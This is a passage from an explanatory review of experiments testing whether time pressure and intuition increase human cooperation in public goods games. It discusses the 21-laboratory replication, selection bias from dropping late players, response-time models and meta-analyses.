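This is what the hypothesis predicts, but only 34 players in the whole experiment were new, trusting and clear about the rules. That is an average of fewer than nine for each combination of game and time condition. With so few people, only a very large difference can reach statistical significance, so a significant result is likely to exaggerate the true effect.

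Rand and Kraft-Todd fitted a straight line to show how the effect of time pressure changes with trust, which they measured from 1 to 7. The line implies that time pressure raises a newcomer's contribution by about 17 cents at the highest level of trust and lowers it by about 22 cents at the lowest, where the hypothesis predicts no change. Few players were that distrustful, so the lower end of the line may mean very little, but the upper end also depends on only a few people.

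Players also rated their trust after deciding how much to give, and someone who has just been generous may feel more trusting. Rand and Kraft-Todd argue that this would produce a general link between trust and giving, not an effect of time pressure confined to trusting newcomers. But their data also show that general link. In the ordinary game, players gave about 3.4 cents more for each extra point of trust they reported, so some of that trust may have resulted from their choice.

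In the sixfold game, time pressure made no difference, either overall or among trusting newcomers. Rand and Kraft-Todd calculated that they had an 84 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the average in their pooled data. But experienced players who had to wait already gave about 37 of the 40 cents on average. For time pressure to add the 3 cents of a typical effect, nearly everyone would have had to give the maximum.

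The contrast between the two games was statistically significant among trusting newcomers. This is evidence against the idea that people who think longer simply avoid extreme answers. But time pressure had no overall effect in either game, so the contrast depends on the same 34 people. Rand and Kraft-Todd called for larger studies.

Rand and Kraft-Todd also used the sixfold game to test how experience changes people. Experienced players might have acquired a selfish habit, or they might have kept the cooperative one and learned not to follow it. A selfish habit should have made them give less under time pressure in the sixfold game, where a moment's thought shows that giving pays, but time pressure did not reduce their giving. Experienced players also reported slightly less trust in their initial feelings about people than newcomers did, averaging 3.7 against 3.9 on a five-point scale. Rand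 and Kraft-Todd took this as preliminary evidence that people keep their cooperative impulse but grow wary of it.

### Calling the game a competition

If experienced players are wary only of games they recognise, the effect of time pressure should return when the game looks new. Cone and Rand (2014) tested this in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* with 751 players on Mechanical Turk. Half read the usual instructions about a group and its common project, while the rest read that they would compete with three opponents. The payoffs were the same in both versions, and each player again had 40 cents.

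Many people missed the time limits, including 36 per cent of those under time pressure, but Cone and Rand kept everyone in the analysis. The median player took 9 seconds under time pressure and 21 seconds with a delay. Hurried players gave significantly more than those who had to wait when the game had the competitive wording, but there was no significant difference with the usual wording.

Rand, Newman and Wurzbacher had seen a similar pattern earlier that year among 899 players, but the gap between the two wordings was not statistically significant. When Cone and Rand combined the two experiments, time pressure had a clear effect under the competitive wording (p = 0.003, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about three times in a thousand if time pressure had no effect). It still had no significant effect under the usual wording.

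Hurried players who read about opponents gave more than hurried players who read the cooperative version, which described a common project. This makes it less likely that hurried people just follow cues about how to behave, since they would then have given less after reading about opponents. Hurried players were also not choosing at random, because random choices would have brought the average closer to half of the money, and time pressure moved it further above half.

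Cone and Rand's explanation is that the competitive wording made a familiar game seem new, so players fell back on their habits. They randomly assigned both the wording and the time limits, which makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between newcomers and experienced players. But the experiment shows only that the wording mattered. They did not measure how new the game seemed to players, and "opponents" differs from "members of the group" in more than familiarity.

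## Why did the registered replication find no effect?

In the time-pressure experiments of 2012, about half of the players who had to decide within 10 seconds took longer, and the researchers left them out of the main comparison. In *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and colleagues (2013) argued that leaving them out had produced the finding that time pressure increases cooperation. They ran five experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries, and none confirmed the finding.

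In *Rand et al. reply*, Rand, Greene and Nowak (2013) reanalysed their data as their critics had suggested and concluded that the effect was not an artefact. But the reanalysis weakened the evidence for it. With the late players included, neither experiment showed a significant difference on its own, as Bouwmeester and colleagues later pointed out, although the two combined did.

Much of the dispute since then has been about which players to count. An intention-to-treat analysis compares all players assigned to each condition, whether or not they obeyed the time limit. A compliant-only analysis drops players who answered too late under time pressure or too soon under time delay.

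### Eight comparisons on Mechanical Turk

*Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2014) compared time pressure with time delay eight times and never found a significant effect. In its first experiment, some players had human partners and others had computers that contributed random amounts. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts an effect only with human partners, because a habit learned from dealing with people should not apply to a computer. One group had human partners whose contributions they did not know, as in the 2012 experiments. In that group, players under time pressure gave 20.8 cents out of 40 on average, and those who had to wait gave 17.1. With only 33 and 35 players, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

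Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester then tested whether their changes to the procedure had hidden the effect. They had explained the payoffs more fully, which might have prompted everyone to deliberate. Their players also typed an amount instead of moving a slider, and the computer enforced the delay. They removed these differences one at a time over three more experiments and still found no effect. In the last experiment, which included only self-described newcomers, the 38 players under time pressure gave 19.4 cents on average and the 36 who waited gave 21.7.

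Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester thought it unlikely that these people had lied about being new. They had asked again after the game, promising to pay people regardless of their answer, and seven then admitted they had experience. They also objected that no result could count against the hypothesis if self-described newcomers were considered honest when they showed the effect and liars when they didn't. And they doubted that playing one such game could undo a habit learned over a lifetime, although Rand's group classed anyone who had played even once as experienced.

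Like the 2012 researchers, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester dropped players who missed the time limits. If Tinghög and colleagues were right about the bias this causes, that bias should have made Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester more likely to find an effect. But most of Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's groups had between 30 and 50 players, too few to rule out a modest effect.

### Twenty-one laboratories

Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester next proposed a much larger repeat of the 2012 experiment in which students had $4 each. Rand supplied the original materials and vetted the protocol. Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries took part, and the analysis included 3,596 participants. Each laboratory registered its plans before starting, and the final report includes every completed experiment, whatever its result. Bouwmeester and colleagues also decided in advance that the intention-to-treat analysis would be the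 main one, and planned a second analysis of only the compliant participants if more than 10 per cent disobeyed the time limits.

Far more than 10 per cent did. Rand had suggested putting a timer on the screen, which the original experiment lacked, but 65.9 per cent of participants under time pressure still answered late. Under time delay, only 7.5 per cent answered too soon. The two analyses gave very different answers:

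| Participants included | Number | Effect of time pressure in the replication | Effect in the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,596 | −0.37 | 8.6 |
| Those who obeyed the time limits | 2,276 | 10.37 | 15.31 |
| Those new to such games | 2,000 | −2.19 | – |
| Those who understood the payoffs | 2,304 | −0.64 | – |
| Those who met all three conditions | 792 | 12.34 | – |

The effects are in percentage points of the most a player could give, so −0.37 means that participants under time pressure gave about 1.5 cents less out of $4. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data, runs from −2.60 to 1.86. The original experiment was too small to give a precise estimate. With all participants counted, its estimate was 8.6, with an interval from −1.84 to 19.00. That interval includes zero, so the original experiment had not established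 an effect either.

The effect ranged from −9.36 to 7.87 across the laboratories, about as much variation as chance would produce if the true effect were the same everywhere. There is therefore little sign that averaging concealed a real effect in some countries.

Time pressure did not increase giving even among newcomers and people who understood the game, where defenders of the hypothesis expect the clearest effect. The effect of time pressure also did not clearly depend on trust. It changed by −0.14 percentage points (interval −1.38 to 1.09) for each extra point of trust that participants reported.

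Rand and Kraft-Todd found a large effect of time pressure among people who were both trusting and new to the games. Bouwmeester and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on trust among newcomers only after also excluding people who misunderstood the game or missed the time limits. In that group, the effect tended to shrink as trust rose, the opposite of the prediction, but this trend was not statistically significant.

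### How dropping slow players creates an effect

The compliant-only result is a difference of 10 points across 21 laboratories, which is unlikely to be chance. But such a difference can appear even when time pressure has no effect, so it does not establish that the replication succeeded.

Suppose that 40 per cent of people naturally decide fast and give 70 per cent of their money, while the other 60 per cent decide slowly and give 50 per cent. Random assignment puts the same mix of people in each condition. If time pressure doesn't change how much anyone gives, the average gift in both conditions is 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50, or 58 per cent, and an intention-to-treat analysis correctly shows no difference.

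Now suppose that the slow people under time pressure miss the limit and the researchers drop them. Only fast people remain in that condition, and they give 70 per cent. In the delay condition, everyone can wait 10 seconds, so nobody is dropped and the average is still 58 per cent. The comparison now shows a 12-point effect that does not exist.

Dropping people who answer too soon under time delay can increase the false effect. If 5% of people answer too soon and all of them are fast, dropping them lowers the delay average to 57.4 and raises the false effect to 12.6 points.

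The example assumes that people who decide fast are more generous even without time pressure, as Rand, Greene and Nowak had found in 2012.

In the Copenhagen laboratory's results, excluding people who didn't follow the timing instructions reverses the apparent effect of time pressure. The 107 people assigned to time pressure gave 53.5 per cent of their money on average, 7.5 points less than the 109 assigned to time delay, who gave 61.0 per cent. Only 42 of the 107 answered within the limit, and they gave 73.3 per cent. In the delay condition, the 100 people who waited as instructed gave 60.0 per cent. If only the people who followed the instructions are compared, time pressure appears to raise giving by 13.3 points. The 65 people excluded for answering late had given only about 41 per cent on average.

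This gap between punctual and late players does not prove that selection was the cause, because it would also appear if time pressure made people more generous only when they answered in time.

### Could the full comparison hide a real effect?

An intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of telling people to hurry, which may differ from the effect of hurrying. If nobody obeyed the instruction, the two conditions would look alike even if hurrying made people much more generous. Bouwmeester and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which is serious because two thirds of the participants under time pressure answered late.

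In a reply published alongside the replication, Rand was glad that the result from compliant participants alone matched his own, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*. He accepted that the null result with everyone included raised "important questions about the existence of a causal effect", but considered the data ambiguous because they fitted both a real effect and selection bias. He also presented additional analyses supporting a real effect. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, summarise his case for excluding late players. People who miss the limit may never have switched to relying on intuition, so counting them dilutes the effect on those who did.

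Including people who missed the time limit can explain only part of the gap between the two analyses. If time pressure raised giving by 10.37 points among the 34.1 per cent who met the limit and had no effect on the rest, the average rise across the whole condition would be about 3.5 points, above the 1.86 at the top of the replication's interval. But the replication could have missed a smaller effect, because a rise of 5 points among those who met the limit would average only 1.7 points across the condition.

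Bouwmeester and colleagues also argue that if there is no difference overall, a real increase in giving among those who obeyed requires a real decrease among those who did not. For the whole 10.37 points to be genuine, being told to hurry would have to make the late players give roughly 6 points less than they would have given after a delay. Under the social heuristics hypothesis, that would mean people told to decide quickly deliberated more than people told to stop and think. Bouwmeester and colleagues allow that this is possible but say it needs evidence of its own. Without such evidence, they consider selection bias the most straightforward explanation.

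The decision times also count against the idea that the replication found no effect because many participants missed the 10-second limit. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, average times were between 11.5 and 15.3 seconds under time pressure and between 22.0 and 33.7 seconds under time delay, so participants under time pressure still decided in roughly half the time of those told to wait. In Copenhagen, participants who missed the limit took about 17 seconds, compared with 27 for people in the delay condition. In the remaining laboratory, in Allahabad, India, participants under time pressure took 41 seconds on average, and only eight of 88 met the limit. Leaving out this laboratory does not change the overall pattern.

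So the intention-to-treat result is better evidence than the replication's critics acknowledge. It compares people who differed considerably in how long they thought, even if few of them thought for less than 10 seconds. Researchers needed participants who would obey the 10-second limit to find out how deciding that quickly affects cooperation.

### When most people obey the limit

In the first of Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's earlier experiments, only three of 135 players under time pressure answered late, and the rest took less than four seconds on average. The researchers found no significant effect, but with so few players in each group, they had little chance of detecting a small one.

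Isler, Maule and Starmer tried to solve the problem with 935 people in the United Kingdom, who each had 40 pence to keep or contribute. In earlier experiments, players first saw the slider on the decision screen, and only those in the delay condition had time to learn how it worked. Isler and his colleagues had everyone practise with it before reading the rules. They also told players that anyone who missed the time limit would earn nothing from the game. As a result, 90.0 per cent followed the timing rule under time pressure and 92.7 per cent under time delay, with average decision times of 6.9 and 32.9 seconds.

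They also tested three versions of the instructions. The short version was close to the 2012 text. The long version added formulas and worked calculations, as economists often do. The third added an on-screen calculator to the short version so players could try out different contributions.

| Instructions | Effect of time pressure (percentage points) | 95% interval | Players who understood the dilemma |
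|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7.44 | −0.22 to 15.10 | 43% |
| Long | −0.49 | −7.93 to 6.95 | 32% |
| Short with calculator | 4.75 | −2.81 to 12.32 | 51% |

These figures include everyone, even those who answered late. Dropping the few who disobeyed lowered the result for the short instructions only slightly, from 7.44 to 7.12 points. Because nearly everyone obeyed, there is little reason left to argue about whom to count.

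Isler and colleagues say this is the first time-pressure experiment on a social dilemma from outside Rand's group to find evidence that intuition favours cooperation. They also think the result supports Rand's view that people who miss the time limit have not been made to rely on intuition. They had expected no effect with the long instructions, because so much calculation might make everyone deliberate. When the other two versions of the instructions are combined, the effect is 6.09 points (interval 0.70 to 11.48).

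This overstates the evidence for an effect. For the short instructions, the difference was significant in a test that ranks the contributions (p = 0.025), but the interval around the average difference just includes zero. The gap between the short and long versions could also be due to chance. Averaged over all three versions, the effect is about 4 points, and a rough calculation gives an interval that includes zero. The case for an effect therefore depends on accepting the stated reason for setting the long version aside.

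They also found that, with the short instructions, time pressure had a significant effect among players who understood the dilemma but not among the rest. The hypothesis predicts this, because only people who understand the payoffs can see that they would earn more by keeping the money. But the two estimates were so imprecise that the effects may not differ. In the much larger replication, time pressure made no difference among those who understood the game.

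Other evidence supports Rand's view. Everett, Ingbretsen and colleagues reported in *Deliberation erodes cooperative behavior* that deliberation reduced cooperation even when they eliminated selection bias and used a control condition.

In 2021, however, Isler and colleagues found no effect in a larger experiment that again penalised people for missing the time limit. Among the 1,384 people with a limit, 93.6 per cent of those under time pressure and 88.9 per cent of those under time delay obeyed it. In one game people could give tokens to a pool, and in the other they could take tokens from one. Across both games, people under time pressure gave or left an average of 6.31 out of 10 tokens, compared with 6.43 for those who had to wait. The difference was not significant (p = 0.408), and there was no sign that the effect of time pressure differed between the games.

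Poor compliance is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that the 21 laboratories found no effect. The 10-second limit may have been too long, since participants' answers about how they had decided suggested that it did not reduce deliberation. But the experiments that found an effect in 2012 and 2018 used the same limit, so anyone who dismisses the null result for this reason must also doubt those results.

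Isler and colleagues responded by cutting the time limit to 5 seconds in a second experiment with 1,597 people. Responses under time pressure took 5.17 seconds on average, so many people must have missed the new limit. The main comparison still included everyone. People under time pressure now cooperated slightly less than people who had to wait, 6.20 tokens against 6.50 (p = 0.043). This difference came from the game in which players could take from the pool. In the ordinary game, time pressure did not change the average contribution.

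One result in the ordinary game did fit the social heuristics hypothesis. Only 0.8 per cent of players under the 5-second limit gave nothing, compared with 4.8 per cent of those who had to wait. But Isler and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and in their first experiment slightly more players gave nothing under time pressure (3.1 per cent) than after a delay (2.0 per cent).

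## Do fast choices show what people's intuitions are?

In the 2012 studies without time limits, people who decided quickly gave more. Treating this as evidence that intuition is generous requires inferring that fast choices are intuitive because intuition is fast. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) object to that inference in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*. Several things affect how long a choice takes, and one of the most important is how easy the choice is. Most people would choose quickly between $5 and $50 and slowly between two flats they liked equally, whatever kind of thinking they used.

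### How preference builds up to a choice

Evidence-accumulation models describe this pattern mathematically. In the best-known version, the drift diffusion model, a person choosing between giving and keeping has a running total of preference that starts at zero and moves up and down partly at random. They give if the total reaches a threshold *a* first, and keep if it reaches −*a* first. The drift *v* is the total's average movement per unit of time. It is far from zero when the person clearly prefers one option, and zero when they have no preference.

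If the random movement has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the person gives with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−2*av*)). The total finishes at *a* with probability *P* and at −*a* otherwise, so it finishes at *a*(2*P* − 1) on average. It moves towards that point at an average speed of *v*, so the average decision takes *a*(2*P* − 1)/*v*. With *a* set to 1:

| Drift towards giving | Chance of giving | Average decision time |
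|---|---|---|
| 0 (torn) | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |

Someone who leans equally strongly towards keeping takes just as long and has the opposite chances.

Suppose that half the players in a game strongly prefer to give (a drift of 2) and the other half mildly prefer to keep (−0.5). The average decision to give takes 0.58 units of time and the average decision to keep takes 0.91, so giving looks intuitive. If a lower multiplier weakens the first half's preference for giving to 0.5 and strengthens the second half's preference for keeping to −2, the two times swap and keeping looks intuitive. Everyone in both games decides by the same process, which favours neither option.

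### Reversing the link by changing the payoffs

Krajbich and colleagues tested this prediction with a public goods game much like the one from 2012. They recruited 204 students in Zurich who had never played such a game and analysed the 175 who later answered two questions about the payoffs correctly. Each student made three decisions, with no time limit and no feedback in between. The pool's multiplier was 1.2, 2 or 3.6. Students always earned more by keeping their money, but a higher multiplier made giving cost them less and benefit the group more.

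| Multiplier | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 2 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 3.6 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Students who decided quickly gave significantly less than those who decided slowly when giving was expensive, and significantly more when it was cheap. With the multiplier from the 2012 study, the difference was not significant (p = 0.12) and was in the opposite direction to the original result. The faster half's contributions changed far more with the multiplier than the slower half's, but they should have changed little if fast choices came from a fixed habit.

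Krajbich and colleagues also analysed a dictator game in which 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a more generous split. Selfish choices were significantly faster, with a median of 2.8 seconds compared with 3.1 for generous ones. People chose the selfish split 64 per cent of the time, which suggests that they usually found it the easier choice, and this could explain the difference in speed without a selfish intuition. The researchers estimated how much each person cared about the recipient's money, then calculated how much more that person valued the chosen split than the other one. After they accounted for this difference in value, selfish and generous choices were about equally fast.

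An experimenter can create such a difference in response times by selecting the questions. In another experiment, 41 people chose between $25 immediately and a larger sum later. They chose the immediate money about half the time, and did so about as quickly as they chose to wait. When Krajbich and colleagues excluded from their analysis the questions on which waiting was most attractive, the remaining choices of the immediate money were significantly faster than those to wait.

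### Slow choices and inner conflict

Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015), in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, report seven studies of why some people take longer to decide. In the first three, people who contributed a moderate amount took longer than those who gave nearly everything or nearly nothing. The next two traced differences in speed to conflict between self-interest and the wish to cooperate. When the researchers increased that conflict, people took longer and more often contributed moderate amounts.

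In data that Evans and Rand pooled from 1,454 people, the most selfish and most generous choices were the fastest, and choices in between took longer. Whether fast deciders look generous therefore depends on which extreme is more common. *Cooperation, Response Time, and Social Value Orientation*, a meta-analysis of eight studies with 5,232 people, separates participants by how much they generally care about other people's payoffs. It reports that strongly prosocial people are quick to cooperate and strongly individualistic people are quick to defect.

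This explains how researchers could use the same reasoning to reach opposite conclusions. In *Giving is a question of time*, Lohse, Goeschl and Diederich asked more than 3,400 members of the public whether they would contribute to a real public good. Contributors took 40 per cent longer than those who declined, which the researchers took as evidence that deliberation is associated with giving and intuition with free-riding. But contributors may have taken longer because they found the decision harder.

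### What changes when the experimenter sets the time

Randomly assigning people to a time limit avoids this problem, because generous people can no longer sort themselves into the fast group. Krajbich and colleagues say that their argument does not cover time-pressure experiments. In the last two studies by Evans and colleagues, encouraging people to rely on intuition increased cooperation without making them feel less torn or choose more extreme amounts. How quickly people choose to decide and how they respond to an intuition prompt therefore seem to measure different things.

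Even a real effect of time pressure would not show that people have two kinds of thinking, because a single process could produce it. In an accumulation model, hurrying can move both thresholds closer to zero, so that less evidence settles the choice. Suppose a torn person leans slightly towards giving at first, so their total starts at 0.25 instead of zero. With thresholds at 1 and −1, they give 62.5 per cent of the time. With thresholds at 0.5 and −0.5, the same starting point is already halfway to the threshold for giving, and they give 75 per cent of the time. *Fast deliberation is related to unconditional behaviour in iterated Prisoners’ Dilemma experiments* (2022) uses a drift diffusion analysis that allows for people's intuitive attitudes in this way, as well as the speed at which information builds up.

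The initial lean could be a habit from daily life, so this possibility is compatible with much of the social heuristics hypothesis. It removes only the assumption that a separate, slower system has to correct the habit.

Researchers still disagree about whether one process can account for both intuitive and deliberate decisions. Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, compared several models of how 128 people chose between pairs of stocks. Each person made 60 choices using predictions from four experts, whose past accuracy they could see. Half the participants were told to decide spontaneously and as fast as possible, and the rest to reflect and take their time. Those told to reflect took an average of 9.2 seconds, compared with 5.6 for the others, and chose the better stock slightly more often (91 per cent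 against 87).

The most successful model was a network in which the experts' predictions and the two stocks strengthen or weaken one another until the network settles on one stock. It predicts a slow, uncertain choice when the experts' predictions conflict. This model best fitted the choices, decision times and confidence of 59 per cent of participants, and Forst and Glöckner found that the share of participants best fitted by each model did not differ significantly between the fast and deliberating groups. Participants told to deliberate did not switch to step-by-step calculation, and their choices matched the network's predictions more closely than the fast group's did.

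Forst and Glöckner's experiment is good evidence that people can take longer and choose better without changing their method. It is much weaker evidence about cooperation, because the participants were looking for a right answer and nobody else's money was at stake. With about 64 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference between the groups. Forst and Glöckner did not test evidence-accumulation models, and they warn against concluding that intuition and deliberation are the same process in general.

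### Mistakes that look like generosity

A second problem is that hurried people make more mistakes, even when they are randomly assigned to hurry. In the standard public goods game, a selfish player does best by giving nothing, so any mistake such a player makes looks like generosity.

Suppose players who understand the game give 30 per cent of their money on average, and confused players, who pick amounts more or less at random, give 50 per cent. If 20 per cent of players are confused when they have time to think, the average contribution is 34 per cent. If time pressure raises that share to 40 per cent, the average rises to 38 per cent, though nobody has become more generous.

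Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2018), in *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time*, designed games that expose such mistakes. Each of four players had $10. A player earned the most by giving $3 in one version and $7 in the other. Anyone who gave less reduced their own earnings and everyone else's, which neither a selfish nor a generous person should want to do. The group earned the most when everyone gave $9.

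The researchers first let 160 students take as long as they liked. In the $3 version, the faster deciders gave more than the slower ones ($5.54 against $4.56), as in 2012. In the $7 version, they gave less ($6.08 against $7.05). The slower deciders responded strongly to the change in payoffs, while the faster deciders gave similar amounts in both versions. The faster half also made 73 per cent of the clear mistakes.

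Recalde and colleagues then randomly assigned another 160 students to decide within 35 seconds or to wait at least that long. They also changed the payoffs so that giving the full $10 was a clear mistake too.

| Selfish player's best contribution | Average under time pressure | Average under time delay |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $5.85 | $5.43 |
| $7 | $5.55 | $7.38 |

Students under time pressure made about two thirds of the mistakes. A time limit in these games could therefore make students look generous or selfish, depending on where the experimenter had placed the best selfish choice.

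Fast students responded to the payoffs in Zurich but not in these experiments, perhaps because the Zurich game was easier to understand. In Zurich, Krajbich and colleagues changed only one number and excluded students who misunderstood the payoffs, so fast choices probably reflected clear preferences. Recalde and colleagues kept everyone, and their students had to find the best choice in a table of payoffs they had only just seen. Recalde and colleagues acknowledge that this complexity may have led to more mistakes, so their error rates are a poor guide to mistakes in the simpler 2012 game.

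Goeschl and Lohse (2018), in *Cooperation in public good games. Calculated or confused?*, measured confusion in a public good game. Participants in Heidelberg played once with people and once with three computer players, whose contributions the experimenters had fixed in advance. Computers cannot benefit from money, so contributing to their pool helps nobody. Among participants who played with the computers first, about half still contributed something.

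Some people who contributed when playing with computers may have been following a cooperative habit, or may have wanted to return money to the experimenter. Goeschl and Lohse cite an earlier experiment by Ferraro and Vossler as evidence against such explanations. In that experiment, giving people a table of payoffs cut the share who contributed when playing with computers from 60 to 15 per cent. A table makes the payoffs clearer but should not make people less generous.

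Goeschl and Lohse found little sign that ordinary time pressure confuses players, since a seven-second limit did not significantly increase giving to the computers. With human partners, players under time pressure gave 47 per cent of their money, compared with 56 per cent for players with no limit (p = 0.097), and more of them gave nothing (22 per cent against 12). The reduction seemed to come from players who had given nothing to the computers and so presumably understood the game. But a rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that this difference between confused and unconfused players could be due to chance.

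Harsher penalties for missing the time limit may have caused more confusion. When late players lost their whole attendance fee or all their earnings from the game, participants gave the computers 35 to 37 per cent of their money, compared with 24.5 per cent without a time limit. The evidence for this increase is weak (p = 0.083 and 0.053). If the effect is real, heavy penalties like the one Isler and colleagues used could reduce late answers but increase confusion among people who answer in time.

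Researchers usually deal with confusion by excluding people who fail questions about the payoffs, and the 21-laboratory replication found no effect of time pressure among those who passed. But players usually answer these questions after the game, without a time limit, so someone who was confused when choosing under time pressure may have worked out the answer by then. If time pressure makes some people fail the questions, excluding them also undoes the random assignment, just as excluding late players does.

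Confusion cannot easily explain Cone and Rand's result, because time pressure moved the average away from what random choices would produce. Rand and Kraft-Todd's sixfold game is weaker evidence against confusion. Hurried mistakes should have lowered contributions in that game, and time pressure made no difference. But the main analysis excluded players who misunderstood the payoffs, which removed many such mistakes from the data.

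## Across all the human experiments, does deliberation lower cooperation?

Most experiments on time pressure and cooperation had too few players to measure an effect of two or three percentage points. Researchers have therefore pooled the results in meta-analyses, which average across studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. The first large meta-analysis supported the social heuristics hypothesis. Later ones estimated an effect closer to zero, and researchers disagree about which experiments belong in the average.

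### Pure and strategic cooperation

*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) pooled 67 studies in which 17,647 people played economic games under conditions that encouraged either intuition or deliberation. Rand distinguished pure cooperation, which always leaves a player worse off, from strategic cooperation, which can leave the player better off if the other player responds well.

The trust game involves both pure and strategic cooperation. The first player can send money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. Capraro (2019) explains in *The dual-process approach to human sociality* that the second player never gains by returning money in a one-shot game, so returning it is pure cooperation. Sending money is strategic because the first player profits if enough comes back.

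The social heuristics hypothesis predicts that deliberation reduces pure cooperation but not strategic cooperation. Rand found 17.3 per cent more pure cooperation when researchers promoted intuition, and no significant difference in strategic cooperation. This fits the prediction, but finding a significant effect for only one kind of cooperation does not prove that the two effects differ. Three statistical tests gave no sign that unpublished null results had inflated the average effect.

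The 17.3 per cent is a relative increase. Other researchers usually report the effect as a percentage of the money players could give, and on that scale it is about 6 percentage points.

### Why the averages differ

*The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 people. Promoting intuition raised cooperation by 2.19 percentage points on average (p = 0.005), or about 9 cents out of $4. Rand responded to an early version of this analysis with a new one, *Intuition, Deliberation, and Cooperation* (2019), which covers 91 experiments on pure cooperation.

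| Meta-analysis | Players counted | Effect of promoting intuition | Effect without emotion instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand, 2016 | Those who followed instructions | About 6.1 | – |
| Rand, 2016 | Everyone | About 4.2 | – |
| Rand, 2019 | Everyone | 3.1 | 1.6 (p = 0.009) |
| Kvarven and colleagues | Everyone | 2.19 | 1.0 (p = 0.076) |
| Kvarven and colleagues, preregistered experiments only | Everyone | 0.79 (not significant) | – |

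The effects are in percentage points. The two figures for 2016 come from Kvarven and colleagues' comparison of their result with Rand's.

For his main estimate in 2016, Rand excluded players who had disobeyed instructions, such as those who answered late under time pressure. Including them shrinks the effect by almost a third. He defended the exclusion by arguing that players who obeyed did not differ measurably from the rest. Kvarven and colleagues checked this against data his group had published in 2014 (see the appendix to their paper, *Supplemental Online Material A*). Players in India were about 25 percentage points less likely to obey than Americans, and they gave slightly less. Older players were also less likely to obey, but they gave more. Excluding people therefore changes who is being compared, although these two differences would bias the comparison in opposite directions.

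Exclusions also affected the experiments with writing prompts. The published result of one of the 2012 experiments covers 343 people, but Kvarven and colleagues count 864 participants. The rest were left out, apparently because they wrote less than the instructions required.

New data also lowered the average effect. A replication across 21 laboratories found no effect, and Kvarven and colleagues counted each laboratory as a separate experiment, so this one project supplies a quarter of their 82 experiments.

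The two analyses also included different games. Kvarven and colleagues used only one-shot games in which everyone chooses at the same time. Rand also included second players in trust games and the last round of some repeated games. He argued that Kvarven and colleagues found no significant effect without emotion instructions because they left these out. When they added those games, their estimate stayed at about 1 point, with a 95 per cent interval of −0.01 to 2.11 in one version.

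An interval that only just includes zero is weak evidence that there is no effect. But even if Rand's estimate of 1.6 points is right, the effect is only about 6 cents out of $4. Kvarven and colleagues' estimate comes to about 4 cents, so the two analyses differ much more in statistical significance than in effect size.

### Six experiments on heart and brain

Both analyses found that telling players to rely on emotion over reason, or the reverse, works far better than the other methods. Six of the 82 experiments in Kvarven and colleagues' analysis did this. The table shows the average effect that their analysis implies for each method.

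| Method of promoting intuition | Effect (percentage points) | Players who followed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Depletion | 0.4 | 99% |
| Time pressure | 0.6 | 76% |
| Cognitive load | 1.3 | 100% |
| Recalling successful intuition or reasoning | 1.8 | 81% |
| Other prompts | 3.2 | 100% |
| Instructions to rely on emotion | 15.5 | 100% |

Only the emotion instructions have an effect significantly different from that of time pressure. Kvarven and colleagues suspect that players treat these instructions as a hint about how to behave. Players told to "use your heart" may conclude that the experimenter wants kindness, while those told to "use your brain" may conclude that they should work out their own gain and avoid being exploited. A 10-second limit gives no such hint, because a player who guesses that the study is about speed still doesn't know which choice the researchers expect.

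People associate emotion with cooperation. Levine, Barasch and colleagues (2018), in *Signaling emotion and reason in cooperation*, told 364 people about someone who had played a prisoner's dilemma, and offered a chance of a $75 bonus for guessing that person's choice. When the player had reported deciding "based on emotion", 60.7 per cent guessed that the player had cooperated, compared with 23.2 per cent when the player had reported deciding "based on reason". People who share these expectations would know which choice was expected of them if an experimenter told them to use emotion or reason.

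Levine's team, which included Rand, also has evidence against the simplest version of this objection. In their later experiments, players who relied on emotion tended to cooperate only when they believed their partner had cooperated, while players who relied on reason tended to defect whatever they believed. People who had simply heard a request to be nice would have had less reason to base their choice on what they thought their partner had done.

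In *Affect and prosocial behavior*, Gärtner, Andersson and colleagues (2022) assigned 1,828 Swedish adults to decide with their hearts, decide with their brains, or decide without either instruction while playing several games for money. On a combined measure of generosity, where zero is the average for all participants, the heart group scored 0.09, the group without instructions 0.02 and the brain group −0.11. The gap between heart and brain is about a third of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider fairly small. Most of it came from the brain group being less generous than the group without instructions. The difference between the heart group and the group without instructions was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

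The instructions may have changed how people thought as well as what they believed the researchers wanted. Gärtner and colleagues asked participants to imagine drawing a jellybean from one of two bowls and winning a prize if it was coloured. The large bowl had 9 coloured beans out of 100, and the small bowl had 1 out of 10. The small bowl gives the better chance, but people who don't think carefully may be tempted by the larger number of winning beans in the other. In the brain group, 70 per cent chose the small bowl, compared with 63 per cent in the heart group. This choice has nothing to do with kindness, although people playing along with the instruction might also have picked the bowl that felt luckier.

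The heart and brain groups differed significantly on five of the six measures, all except the public goods game. Researchers have tested the social heuristics hypothesis mostly with that game, so this result weakens the case that the emotion instructions finally revealed the effect.

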